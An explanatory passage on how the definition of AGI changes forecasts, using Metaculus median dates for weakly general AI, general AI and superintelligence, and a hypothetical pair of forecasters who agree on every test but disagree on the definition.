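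The choice of definition now makes a large difference to forecasts of when general AI will arrive. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI, based on about 1,800 forecasters, and 8 November 2030 for general AI, based on about 1,900. As of December 2026, the first date is nine months away and the second is nearly four years away, about five times as long. The three-year gap would hardly matter if both dates were 40 years away.

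Suppose Ana and Ben both expect an AI system to meet the last of the weaker conditions in 2027, and a robot run by such a system to assemble the model Ferrari in 2030. They agree about every test, but Ana defines AGI by the weaker conditions and Ben by the stronger ones, so she says AGI will arrive in 2027 and he says 2030. A journalist could easily describe her as an optimist and him as a sceptic. If Ana adopted Ben's definition, her forecast would move back three years even though she had learned nothing about AI.

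Conversely, two people might both predict AGI in 2030 because one expects slow progress towards an easy standard and the other expects fast progress towards a hard one. They would still give very different advice to a company deciding whether to hire bookkeepers next year.

Another Metaculus question asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will appear, and the median answer is 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first "general" AI. Medians from different questions can't strictly be added to each other's dates, and only 357 people had answered this one. Even so, the forecasters may really expect superintelligent AI to arrive before AI can assemble a model car, as the "general" AI question requires. Or many of them may have answered the headline without reading the conditions, in which case the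 date for "general" AI isn't a forecast of when those conditions will be met.
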